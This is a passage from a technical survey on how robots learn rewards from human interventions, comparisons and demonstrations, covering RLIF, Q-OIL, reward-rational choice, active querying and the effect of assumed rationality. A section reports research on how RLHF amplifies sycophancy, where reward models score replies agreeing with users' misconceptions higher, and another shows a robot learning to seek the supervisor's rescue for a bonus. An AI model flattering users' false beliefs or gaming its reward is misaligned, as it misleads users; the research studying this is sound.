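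The larger risk is that the supervisor was silent for a reason other than satisfaction with the robot's behavior. MILE can account for silence that occurs because the supervisor misjudged what the robot would do, but under a fixed constraint, silence counts as satisfaction even when the supervisor wasn't paying attention.

Direct evidence about the method is scarce. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tested it as one of the baselines in simulated driving with a human supervisor. After 10,000 steps, it completed 1% of test drives, although the supervisor had controlled the car for 69% of the training steps. This is a poor result, but the method had little silence to learn from because the supervisor was in control so often.

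### Penalising the step before a takeover

RLIF, the algorithm by Luo and colleagues, ignores whether the correction was any good and learns from its timing:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the supervisor intervenes at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the sum of these rewards, without needing a task reward. The corrective actions go into its data with a reward of 0, so the agent learns where other actions lead without being trained to copy them. It can therefore outperform its supervisor.

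For this to work, the supervisor must be more likely to intervene after a bad action than after a good one. Luo and colleagues' proof makes this precise with two policies. One is how the supervisor would act themselves (exp), and the other is the standard by which they judge the robot (ref). They intervene with a probability above one half if the robot's action falls more than δ short of either, and below one half otherwise. If the algorithm maximises the intervention reward exactly, the expected return V of the learned policy satisfies

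$$V^* - V^{\text{learned}} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\ V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here V\* is the best possible return, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's actions or standard.

Suppose the best policy earns 8 points, the supervisor's own steering earns 5, and the policy they judge the robot by earns 7.5. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 0.5. The learned policy falls at most (8 − 7.5) + 0.5 = 1 point short of the best policy. If the supervisor judged the robot by their own steering, the limit would be (8 − 5) + 0.5 = 3.5 points.

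Luo and colleagues call this second limit DAgger's and conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. This conclusion is too strong, because a smaller limit on one algorithm's loss does not show that its actual loss is smaller. They also derive the second limit for a policy that maximises the same intervention reward, not for one that copies corrections. The theorem does support the narrower claim that an agent can benefit from a supervisor's judgement even if the supervisor steers badly.

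A person also used RLIF to teach a real robot arm to unfold a cloth. After seven rounds of training, the arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. But the rule would work less well if people react to several steps of poor progress, as Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings suggest. The penalty would then fall on the last step before the takeover, which might have been a good one. The learning algorithm can still attribute the penalty to the original mistake, but only with enough experience to tell the steps apart.

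### Turning one takeover into several preferences

In Cai and colleagues' method, the program forecasts every ten steps (once a second in the driving task) where the car will go if it repeats its current action, and draws the path on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the supervisor can take over while the car is still safe.

These early corrections create a problem for imitation, because they contain few examples from dangerous states. The program fills the gap with the forecast. It takes the first L states on the predicted path and assumes that the supervisor would prefer their correction a_h to the agent's action a_r in each of them. For every forecast state s̃, the policy minimises

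$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\kappa\,[\ln \pi_\theta(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \ln \pi_\theta(a_r \mid \tilde s)]\big)}$$

with the scale κ set to 0.1. This is the Bradley–Terry model with log-probabilities in place of values. The policy also imitates the actual corrections in the usual way.

Suppose the supervisor turns the delivery robot left four steps before the ledge. With L = 4, the robot also learns to prefer turning left at the next four points on its predicted path. Turning left is probably correct at the first point, but by the fourth the robot would be on the ledge, and the same turn might send it over the edge. Raising L therefore covers more dangerous states but also adds wrong labels. Cai and colleagues' bound on the loss in performance contains one term for the states left out and another for the wrong labels. In the driving task, L = 4 worked best.

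With a human supervisor, the method completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for the best of eight other interactive and non-interactive methods. The person driving alone completed 95%. During training, the person was in control for 29% of steps, compared with 49% for the runner-up. In a separate test with a simulated supervisor, adding preferences to imitation raised the completion rate from 42% to 81%, but preferences alone reached only 4%.

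All the experiments took place in simulation. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume the supervisor knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. If the correction is bad, the method copies it to several states where the supervisor did not make it.

### Letting a task reward judge the correction

An agent that also has a task reward doesn't need to decide in advance what an intervention means. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known example. According to *UniIntervene++*, it stores each correction twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the agent's own experience, and learns from a mixture of the two. A correction gains value only if it leads towards success:

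$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

The same update applies whether the person or the robot chose the action. It still needs a reward r, which in robot experiments often comes from an image classifier that outputs 1 when it detects a finished task and 0 otherwise.

HIL-SERL's results depend heavily on the task and the time available. In *UniIntervene++*, it succeeded in 84% of trials across five tasks on a real robot arm, with a human intervention rate of 54%. When automated controllers made most of the interventions for the same learner, success rose to 90% and the human intervention rate fell below 1%. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiment with four human supervisors, HIL-SERL had learned almost nothing when the runs ended after 8,000 or 12,000 steps. It doesn't use the fact that a person objected, so it has to learn which of the robot's actions were bad from rare successes.

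Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, keep the task reward and add a preference for the supervisor's action over the one it replaced. The preference has a weight that depends on how much better the supervisor's action now looks than the robot's:

$$w(s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-[Q(s,a_h) - Q(s,a_r)]\big)}$$

Here a_r is the action the robot would take now, which may differ from what it did when the supervisor took over. A network learns to reproduce these weights, and to give weights near zero in states where nobody intervened. If the supervisor's action has a value of 8 and the robot's has a value of 6, the weight is 0.88. The weight falls to 0.5 once the robot's action is equally good, and below 0.5 if the robot's action is better.

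With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the two values can differ by only about 1, so the weight should stay between roughly 0.27 and 0.73. This may explain why its average was close to 0.5. In an experiment in which the robot pressed a bell, the full method succeeded in every trial, while fixing the weight at 0.5 in every state lowered success to 76%. A version whose network learned weights of 0.5 for interventions and near zero elsewhere also succeeded every time, but the robot took 3.0 seconds rather than 2.4. Varying the weight between states therefore raised success, and basing it on the two values made the robot faster. Removing the task reward had a larger effect, cutting success to 34%.

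On two harder tasks, pushing a ball and moving a bag of sand, OHP-RL succeeded in 70% and 68% of trials. HIL-SERL succeeded in 36% and 16%, and HG-DAgger in 26% and 12%. SILRI, which combines a task reward with imitation, did about as well as OHP-RL on the sandbag task (66%) but worse on the ball task (46%).

### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

Q-OIL, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, also keeps a task reward. It assumes that a correction is worth trying, even if it is not the best action. Each step under human control earns a small bonus b (0.025 in the main experiments). If the bonus were simply part of the reward, it would also raise the value of the actions that made the supervisor step in, because those actions lead to bonuses.

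The algorithm therefore trains two critics, which are networks that estimate Q-values. With ν = 1 under human control and ν = 0 otherwise, the updates are

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,\nu + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The policy chooses actions that the optimistic critic, Q_opt, assigns high values to, and also imitates the corrections with a small weight of 0.1. Q_opt includes the bonus for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the task critic, which never receives a bonus.

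A single takeover shows the difference between the rules. Suppose that at the fork the delivery robot turns towards the ledge and takes one more step along the path. The supervisor then steers it for three steps across the grass to the long route and hands back control. With this detour the robot takes 16 steps to reach the door, compared with 12 if it had gone the long way from the start.

With imitation learning, the three steps across the grass are added to the robot's training data. The robot learns from this takeover how to get from the ledge path to the long route, but it learns nothing about the fork. It may keep taking the wrong turn and then crossing the grass.

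RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step before the takeover. If the robot can't turn back from the ledge path, this penalty propagates back to the fork and gives the wrong turn a value of −0.99. If it can turn back before anybody intervenes, the wrong turn has no penalty, and the robot only has to learn to turn back in time. It doesn't have to copy the supervisor's crossing, so it doesn't matter whether the supervisor steered well.

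In Q-OIL, the three steps across the grass earn a bonus, which encourages the robot to try them. With a reward of 1 at the door and γ = 0.99, going round is worth 0.99¹² = 0.886. Once the robot has learned the crossing, the wrong turn is worth 0.99¹⁶ = 0.851, so the robot goes round. With a single critic, the three bonuses would add 0.073 to the wrong turn and bring it to 0.924, so the robot would head for the ledge to repeat the rescue.

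Teegavarapu and colleagues found the same problem in simulation. Success was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5 when they used two critics, but performance fell as the bonus grew when they used one. They also argue that the bonus fades by itself, because interventions make up a shrinking share of the data as the robot improves. This works if the robot keeps returning to the same states and collecting examples without a bonus. But an action that only the supervisor has tried in some state would keep its full bonus.

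In two tests on a two-armed robot, Q-OIL improved a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The improved policy fitted a bottle into a backpack pocket in 50% of 30 trials and poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70% of ten. Without the bonus, the same method succeeded in 0% and 30% of trials. A person was also in control for more of the training steps, 25% and 24% compared with 18% and 11% for Q-OIL. The comparison isolates the effect of the bonus well, but ten pouring trials are too few to measure how large that effect is.

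### How good people's corrections are

The case for Q-OIL rests on the poor quality of people's corrections, which left the robot with 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, against 1.91 times for demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues derived these ratios from the values their reference agent had learned. With a reward only at the goal, an action that leads there in n steps has a value of about γⁿ, so

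$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)} = \frac{\ln Q^*(s,a)}{\ln Q^*(s,a^*)}$$

When γ = 0.99, an action worth 0.740 leaves about 30 steps to go and one worth 0.904 leaves about 10, a ratio of 3. Measured from start to finish, 83.0% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference agent would have, including the 30.1% that lost ground.

The ratio exaggerates small delays near the goal. Losing four steps gives a ratio of 3 when the goal is two steps away, but only 1.13 when it is 30 steps away. If a larger share of takeovers than of demonstrated actions happened near the goal, that would explain part of the gap between 3.16 and 1.91.

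Poor corrections can still be useful. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's planned action in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A robot that always copied the person would therefore often take a worse action than it had planned, but it would more often take a better one.

Mo and colleagues tested the effect of less precise corrections. While training the robot to move the sandbag, the supervisor usually brought the arm back close to the right path, but in a second version only moved it away from danger. Success fell from 66% to 30% for SILRI, which imitates corrections, and from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL. Moving the arm away from danger was reasonable, but an algorithm that copied those movements learned to retreat rather than finish the task.

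### Expert and poor supervisors

In simulations, Luo and colleagues varied the supervisor's skill. The table shows final scores for turning a pen with a robot hand and for walking on two legs. Skill and scores are both on a scale where the reference expert is 100. The column headings give the reason for intervening. With HG-DAgger, the supervisor intervened either when the two actions differed greatly or at random.

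| Task and supervisor's skill | RLIF, value gap | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger, action difference | HG-DAgger, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
| Pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking, 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walking, 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |

RLIF learned far more than HG-DAgger when a poor supervisor made value-gap interventions. However, this supervisor was poor only at acting, and decided when to intervene using values from a much better policy. When Luo and colleagues made those values worse too, the walking score under the weakest supervisor fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34. With an expert who intervened at random, HG-DAgger had the best walking score of all. RLIF does well when the supervisor acts poorly but judges well when to intervene, while imitation can match or beat it when the supervisor is skilled.

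Teegavarapu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the success rate of the agent that supplied corrections. Most methods learned quickly from perfect corrections, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead grew as the corrections got worse.

Each group chose a simulated supervisor that suited its own method. Luo and colleagues' supervisor reacts to bad actions, which is what RLIF needs, but they used a different gate for their HG-DAgger runs. Cai and colleagues' supervisor takes over when the forecast path contains a crash, leaves the road or is too slow. They used this supervisor for every method, but early takeovers give imitation learning few examples from dangerous states, which is the problem their method was designed to solve. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the quality of corrections using their own progress gate.

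The choice of gate can change which method looks best. When Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced their progress gate with random interventions, HIL-SERL improved. With a gate that reacts to bad actions, HIL-SERL got worse and HG-DAgger moved up the ranking.

Their test with four human supervisors partly avoids this problem, and Q-OIL again performed best. HG-DAgger made some progress, while RLIF, which had beaten it in Luo and colleagues' simulations, learned almost nothing. But RLIF and HIL-SERL may have needed more than the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available, since both have solved tasks on real robots.

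## How comparisons and interventions are combined in one model

A supervisor may compare two recordings of the delivery robot and later press its stop button. Both responses depend on what the supervisor wants, so the robot should be able to learn a single reward from them. To do that, it needs a human model that covers both kinds of response. Jeon and colleagues proposed one called reward-rational choice.

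### Every response as a choice

Reward-rational choice treats every response as a Boltzmann choice, with a mapping ψ that turns each option in the set C into robot behaviour. The probability that the person chooses option c is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Here r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the trajectory that c stands for. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. Only the options, the mapping and β change from one kind of response to another.

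| Response | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could give | The planned path, bent to pass through the point the push leads to |
| Stop | Press the button or leave it alone | The path so far and then standing still, or the whole planned path |
| Demonstration | Every path the robot could take | The path itself |
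| Praise or criticism | Praise or criticise | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |

For a physical correction, suppose the robot plans to follow the path ξ_R and the supervisor shoves it sideways by Δq. The mapping is

$$\psi(\Delta q) = \xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q$$

The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push over neighbouring steps, so the path bends smoothly while its start and end stay where they were. Since the supervisor could have pushed harder, a half-metre push away from the ledge is also evidence that a whole metre would have been too much. Jeon and colleagues describe a simpler version with only two options, the original path and the improved one, in which the same push shows only that the improved path is better.

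### One belief from two responses

To combine responses, the robot multiplies their probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(c_i \mid r)$$

Each factor has its own options, mapping and β. Bayes' rule then works as it does for a single response.

Suppose the robot considers two reward functions equally likely. If falls matter, the ledge route is worth 6 and the longer route 8. If falls don't matter, the ledge route is worth 8 and the longer route 7, because the parcel is worth a point less than in the first case. When the supervisor stops the robot, they carry the parcel the rest of the way, which is worth 7 in either case.

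The supervisor first compares the two routes and prefers the longer one. At β = 1, this raises the robot's probability that falls matter from 0.5 to 0.77, as before. Later the robot heads for the ledge and the supervisor stops it. Stopping has a value of 7, while letting the robot continue has a value of 6 if falls matter and 8 if they don't. The probability of a stop is therefore 0.73 if falls matter and 0.27 if they don't. After the stop, the robot's probability that falls matter rises to 0.90. If the supervisor hadn't pressed the button, it would have fallen to 0.55.

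People may press a stop button with less thought than they give to a comparison. If stops have β = 0.25, the two probabilities become 0.56 and 0.44, and the stop raises the belief only from 0.77 to 0.81. The robot therefore needs to estimate β for each kind of response, which is difficult.

### When two responses have one cause

Multiplying the probabilities again treats the responses as independent once the reward is fixed. This assumption fails if something other than the reward affects both.

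Suppose there is building work below the ledge on one day in five. On those days the supervisor always prefers the longer route and always stops a robot on the ledge, whatever they normally want. The robot knows how often this happens and has worked out the correct probability of each response on its own. If it multiplies these probabilities, the comparison and the stop together raise its belief that falls matter to 0.80. The correct figure is 0.73, because building work would explain both responses.

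The error grows with every response. If the supervisor prefers the longer route and then stops the robot ten times on the same day, the robot that assumes independence reaches a belief of 0.999. The correct belief is 0.54, because eleven responses that all agree are much more likely on a day with building work than from a supervisor who errs as often as β = 1 implies. A false belief that the ledge is crumbling would have the same effect and could last longer than a day.

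### What the kind of response reveals

Jeon and colleagues point out that the assumption also fails when a robot can learn from several kinds of response, because the person then chooses which kind to give, and that choice depends on what they want.

In the example, the supervisor could only stop the robot or let it continue. Suppose they could also have steered it to the longer route, worth 8 if falls matter and 7 if they don't. With all three options in one set, the stop has a probability of 0.24 if falls matter and 0.21 if they don't. The stop raises the robot's belief that falls matter from 0.77 to only 0.79, because a supervisor who cared about falls would more likely have steered the robot.

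In Jeon and colleagues' own version, the person first chooses a kind of response and then a response of that kind, with a separate rationality parameter for each stage. The researchers tested it with simulated people who could stop or correct a robot on a grid with patches of lava. When every available correction led through lava, a stop was stronger evidence that lava was bad than a stop from someone who could only stop the robot. A robot that used this evidence behaved better afterwards. But when the simulated people picked the kind of response at random, a robot that assumed this choice was deliberate learned a badly distorted reward. Real supervisors may use whichever control is nearest, so it is risky to use this evidence without checking how they choose.

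### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) combines demonstrations with comparisons in a system called DemPref. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot arm's height above the table, and the robot learns the weights. The robot forms a rough initial belief from one or more demonstrations, then refines it by asking for comparisons. The model sets β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons because people find robots hard to control.

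In three simulated tasks, the system needed ten comparisons after one demonstration to reach an accuracy that took 20 to 35 comparisons without one. The paper describes runs of only 25 comparisons, so any figure above 25 must come from longer runs or an extrapolation. On the simulated arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the arm trained with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that system. They did not find it easier to use, partly because each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate. The arm trained on demonstrations alone sometimes learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that it never reached for the goal. Many participants struggled with the keyboard controls,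 so a better controller might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come first, because a demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better questions once it has a rough idea of the reward. Their proof is sound for one question but has a gap for a series, because the robot picks each question without looking ahead, and a series of individually good choices can be worse than some other series. In simulations, starting with demonstrations was consistently better, but only slightly. Jeon and colleagues found the same order without imposing it. When they let a program choose between the two kinds of response in small grid worlds, demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons were better later.

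### Learning without a fixed list of features

A robot that knows only some of the relevant features will misread responses about the others. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that scores every state. They turn each response into comparisons. For a demonstration, the program makes slightly distorted copies and trains the network to score the original above them. It trains the network to score a correction above distorted copies of the correction and above the piece of movement it replaced. When a person compares two clips, the program uses that comparison unchanged, because the person has said only that one clip is better than the other.

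All of these go into the same Bradley–Terry loss. The number of copies determines how much each kind of response counts, which is also one effect of β in reward-rational choice. Mehta and Losey give each kind equal weight.

The first test used 15 simulated people who taught a robot arm to carry coffee, with six responses each. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons gave better results than six responses of one or two kinds. Part of the benefit may come from timing, because the robot learned from all the demonstrations at once but retrained between corrections, so each correction could address a mistake that remained. The network did about as well as a version of reward-rational choice that was given every relevant feature in advance.

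In a second simulation, 500 people with different rewards each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. DemPref did better than the network when it was given all three features, but worse when one was missing. In that case, its behaviour also deteriorated as people answered more questions, because it fitted every answer using only the two remaining features, and answers about the missing feature pushed the weights of those two in the wrong direction.

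Mehta and Losey also recruited 15 people to teach a real robot arm, with five people on each of three tasks. Each person used the new method and three others, again with six responses per method. When the task was to keep the arm away from the person, the new method beat all three. On the other two tasks, it beat two of them but did not significantly outperform the third, which copied people's actions. The other methods used either demonstrations alone or demonstrations and comparisons, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from mixing responses and how much from the learning method.

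Mixing kinds of response can help if people are biased in one kind but not in another. Mehta and Losey describe a person who can't reach across a table, so every demonstration stops short, but who can still recognise a clip in which the arm reaches all the way across. Their method doesn't yet detect such conflicts, and treats both kinds of response as right on average.

### Which question to ask next

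A robot that asks for comparisons can choose which clips to show. The usual criterion is expected information gain, which for a question Q with answer q is

$$I(r; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(q \mid r, Q)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the rewards the robot considers possible. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

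With both rewards equally likely, the robot expects the supervisor to prefer the longer route with probability 0.57, so the first term is 0.98 bits. The second term is 0.68 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.30 bits. If the robot shows the same clip twice, the supervisor is equally likely to choose either one under both rewards, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. A robot that chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were would choose the identical clips.

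Bıyık and colleagues found that volume removal, then a common method for choosing questions, gives its best possible score to a question with identical options. Their example is a question about whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In their user studies, with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm, participants found questions chosen by information gain easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal. In the simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information gain questions.

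People can also answer "about equal" in an extended version of the model. With a threshold δ for the smallest difference they notice, the probability that they prefer A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\delta + r(B) - r(A)\big)}$$

If δ = 1 and the routes are worth 8 and 6, the supervisor picks the better route 73% of the time, picks the worse one 5% of the time, and calls them equal the other 22%. Allowing the supervisor to answer "equal" reduced wrong answers in simulation. In the model, a question is still easy whenever the rewards are far apart, even if the camera angle is confusing.

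Answering questions also takes time. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and stop asking when the result is negative for every question. Suppose the delivery robot keeps asking about the same two routes and the supervisor always prefers the longer one. The expected gains of the first four questions are 0.30, 0.23, 0.11 and 0.04 bits. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot stops after three questions. Somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of the supervisor's time is worth. In the simulations, the researchers tuned the penalty so that questions would end at about the point where learning levelled off. Their proof that this is the best time to stop treats later questions as fixed in advance, but the robot chooses each one after seeing the previous answer.

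The same calculation can compare different kinds of response, as Jeon and colleagues suggest. At the start, showing the supervisor the two routes has an expected gain of 0.30 bits. Heading for the ledge to see whether the supervisor presses the button has an expected gain of 0.16 bits, or 0.01 bits if stops have β = 0.25. It also risks a fall.

Choosing questions actively doesn't always beat choosing them at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared the two on 12 simulated control tasks with error-free simulated answers. For one algorithm, PreferenceEKF, active selection did far worse on two tasks, and those results made its average look unfavourable. A robot can calculate the gain from a question exactly when it has two candidate rewards, but a large neural network needs approximations. According to *Reinforcement Learning from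 Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are.

### Asking about what the teaching missed

Demonstrations can also distort which questions a robot asks. Someone who shows the delivery robot around the yard may watch the ledge carefully but barely notice how close the robot gets to people. A robot that treats these demonstrations as a reliable guide to the person's preferences will infer that closeness doesn't matter, and will have to use its first questions to correct the mistake.

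In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a program sorts the features before the robot asks anything. It keeps what it learned about features that the person taught well, discards what it learned about neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have almost no weight. The robot then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to ask about the neglected features because most of the remaining uncertainty is there. In simulations of an arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, this method improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the usual approach of starting from the demonstrations as they are.

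The robot can also say which features it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on them. To model this, Merker and colleagues give each feature l its own rationality parameter:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, [\varphi_l(A) - \varphi_l(B)]\big)}$$

Here w is the weight of a feature and φ is its total over the clip. Setting β_l to zero means the person ignores that feature, so the robot learns nothing about it from the answer. After an explanation, the robot assumes the person ignores every feature the explanation didn't mention.

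Twelve people tested both ideas on the simulated coffee task. Sorting the features and giving explanations each improved the reward the robot learned after ten questions, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Explanations also made questions easier to answer and reduced participants' workload. But the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test what happens when the program has to find them itself. In simulation, wrongly classifying a well-taught feature as neglected gave the robot a worse start.

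Explanations also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked being the one to balance the features. Participants' rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference.

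In all of these systems, the robot chooses the questions. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) has the teacher choose the pairs while the robot states what it has understood so far. The robot selects the statement that best corrects the teacher's beliefs about what it knows. This addresses a problem Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge, that questions chosen by information gain can make people think the robot hasn't learned something when it has.

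### Whom to ask

When several people can answer, the robot can use a separate β for each person. Suppose a safety engineer has β = 2, the supervisor β = 1 and a distracted visitor β = 0.25. At the start, the expected information gain from asking about the two routes is 0.66 bits for the engineer, 0.30 for the supervisor and 0.02 for the visitor. If the engineer's time costs three times as much as the supervisor's, the robot learns more per dollar by asking the supervisor.

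The most consistent person isn't always the most informative, though. Suppose the robot already knows that the longer route is better but must learn whether the difference is 1 point or 2. A very consistent person will almost always pick the longer route in both cases. Only the frequency of the person's mistakes reveals the size of the difference, so the expected gain is 0.026 bits from someone with β = 1 and 0.003 bits from someone with β = 5.

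*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) isolated this choice by assuming that the robot knows every teacher's β in advance and by picking the questions at random. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023) let teachers differ in expertise and cost as well as rationality. Their algorithms decide when to ask and whom, and did better than baselines that didn't choose actively. The statistical review describes a further step, in which the robot scores every question-person pair and picks the best one.

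A separate β for each person accounts for differences in reliability, but not for differences in what people want. If one supervisor minds falls and another doesn't, a robot that fits a single reward will treat the disagreement as error and may stop asking the one it considers less reliable. *Subspace Inference* raises a related concern that labels from a crowd may mix several sets of preferences, which an algorithm designed for one annotator can't represent.

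## What assumptions about rationality and noise do to the result

A supervisor who means to pick the long route may click on the ledge by accident. Most human models treat every mistake as random and probably not repeated the next time. But people make some mistakes repeatedly, and a robot that treats these as random will learn them as the supervisor's preferences.

### Random and systematic error

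Suppose the long route is worth 8, the ledge route is worth 6, and the supervisor chooses between them with β = 1. The supervisor then picks the long route 88% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the robot can estimate this percentage to within about 6 points, and after 10,000 to within about 0.6. The errors average out, and the estimated difference in value approaches 2.

Now suppose the recording of the long route is dull to watch. This lowers the route's value in the supervisor's judgement by 3 points, although on reflection they don't care how dull a delivery looks. They choose as if the long route were worth 5 points and the ledge 6, so they pick the long route only 27% of the time. More comparisons make the robot more confident in the wrong answer, and after 10,000 it is almost certain that the ledge is better by 1 point.

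Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result of this kind for chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels exactly, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply. For example, if 60% of people prefer the agreeing reply in every pair, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, however many people answer.

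They also measured this gap in publicly available reward models. For each question that contained a misconception, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions, with a larger effect when there were more replies to choose from, and made it rarer on the rest. However, the agreeing and correcting replies were written under different instructions, so the scores may partly reflect style. The experiment also doesn't show whether the gap came from the people who labelled the original data.

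### What β measures

One derivation of Boltzmann choice gives β a concrete meaning. It assumes satisficing, in which a person's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average, and selects the choice rule with the highest entropy (the most random one):

$$\text{maximise}\ -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c P(c)\,v(c) = v_{\max} - \varepsilon$$

The probabilities must also sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln P(c) = β v(c) + constant, which is Boltzmann choice. β is the Lagrange multiplier that makes the average shortfall equal ε. For routes worth 8 and 6, a shortfall of 0.24 corresponds to β = 1, 0.54 to β = 0.5, and 1 to β = 0, which is random choice. A shortfall above 1 needs a negative β, which describes a person who usually picks the worse route.

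The derivation doesn't imply that β stays the same when the options, the controls or the person's mood change, and real mistakes may well follow a pattern it leaves out. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that human models should depend on the person and the context, and should change during the interaction. They concede that researchers use simple models mainly because these make learning tractable, and that more realistic models will probably make learning harder.

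### What a wrong β does

Suppose that falls matter, but the supervisor is careless, with β = 0.2, and picks the long route in 60 of 100 comparisons. The robot starts with two hypotheses that it considers equally likely. Under the first, falls matter, and the ledge is worth 6 and the long route 8. Under the second, falls don't matter, and the ledge is worth 9 and the long route 8. The table shows the robot's belief after the 100 comparisons.

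| β the robot assumes | Expected picks of the long route if falls matter | Expected picks if they don't | Belief that falls matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52 | 49 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 60 | 45 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 88 | 27 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | almost 0 |

At β = 1, 60 picks would be unexpected under either candidate. But 40 mistakes by someone who cares about falls are less likely than 60 mistakes by someone who doesn't, so the robot favors the wrong candidate. After 1,000 comparisons in the same proportion, it assigns a probability of about one in a million to the person caring about falls. Because the robot overestimates β, the person's random errors lead it systematically to the wrong conclusion. If it underestimated β, it would learn more slowly but reach the right one.

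Underestimating β also leads to errors. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 for a supervisor with β = 1 will infer that the long route is better by 4 points instead of 2. This error could matter if the robot has to weigh the difference against a known cost, such as the price of electricity.

A wrong β does no harm if the robot can rescale the reward freely. A robot that assumes β = 1 can explain the 60 picks with a reward difference of 0.4 between the routes, and still takes the longer route. The error matters when something else fixes the scale, such as a list of candidate rewards or a second kind of feedback with its own β.

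### Estimating β for each kind of feedback

A person's choices alone are not enough to separate β from the scale of the reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates β from practice tasks in which the person works towards a reward the researchers assigned. The estimate is the β that makes the person's responses most probable, fitted separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. In the paper's model of a stop, the person sees the whole planned path and chooses when to end it, so a late stop is evidence that the earlier part was worth completing.

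They tested this in small grid worlds with simulated people. The program was given five responses for each of four practice rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated people followed Boltzmann choice, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. Always assuming β = 1 worked much worse if the person's responses were very noisy. Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, as in the delivery example.

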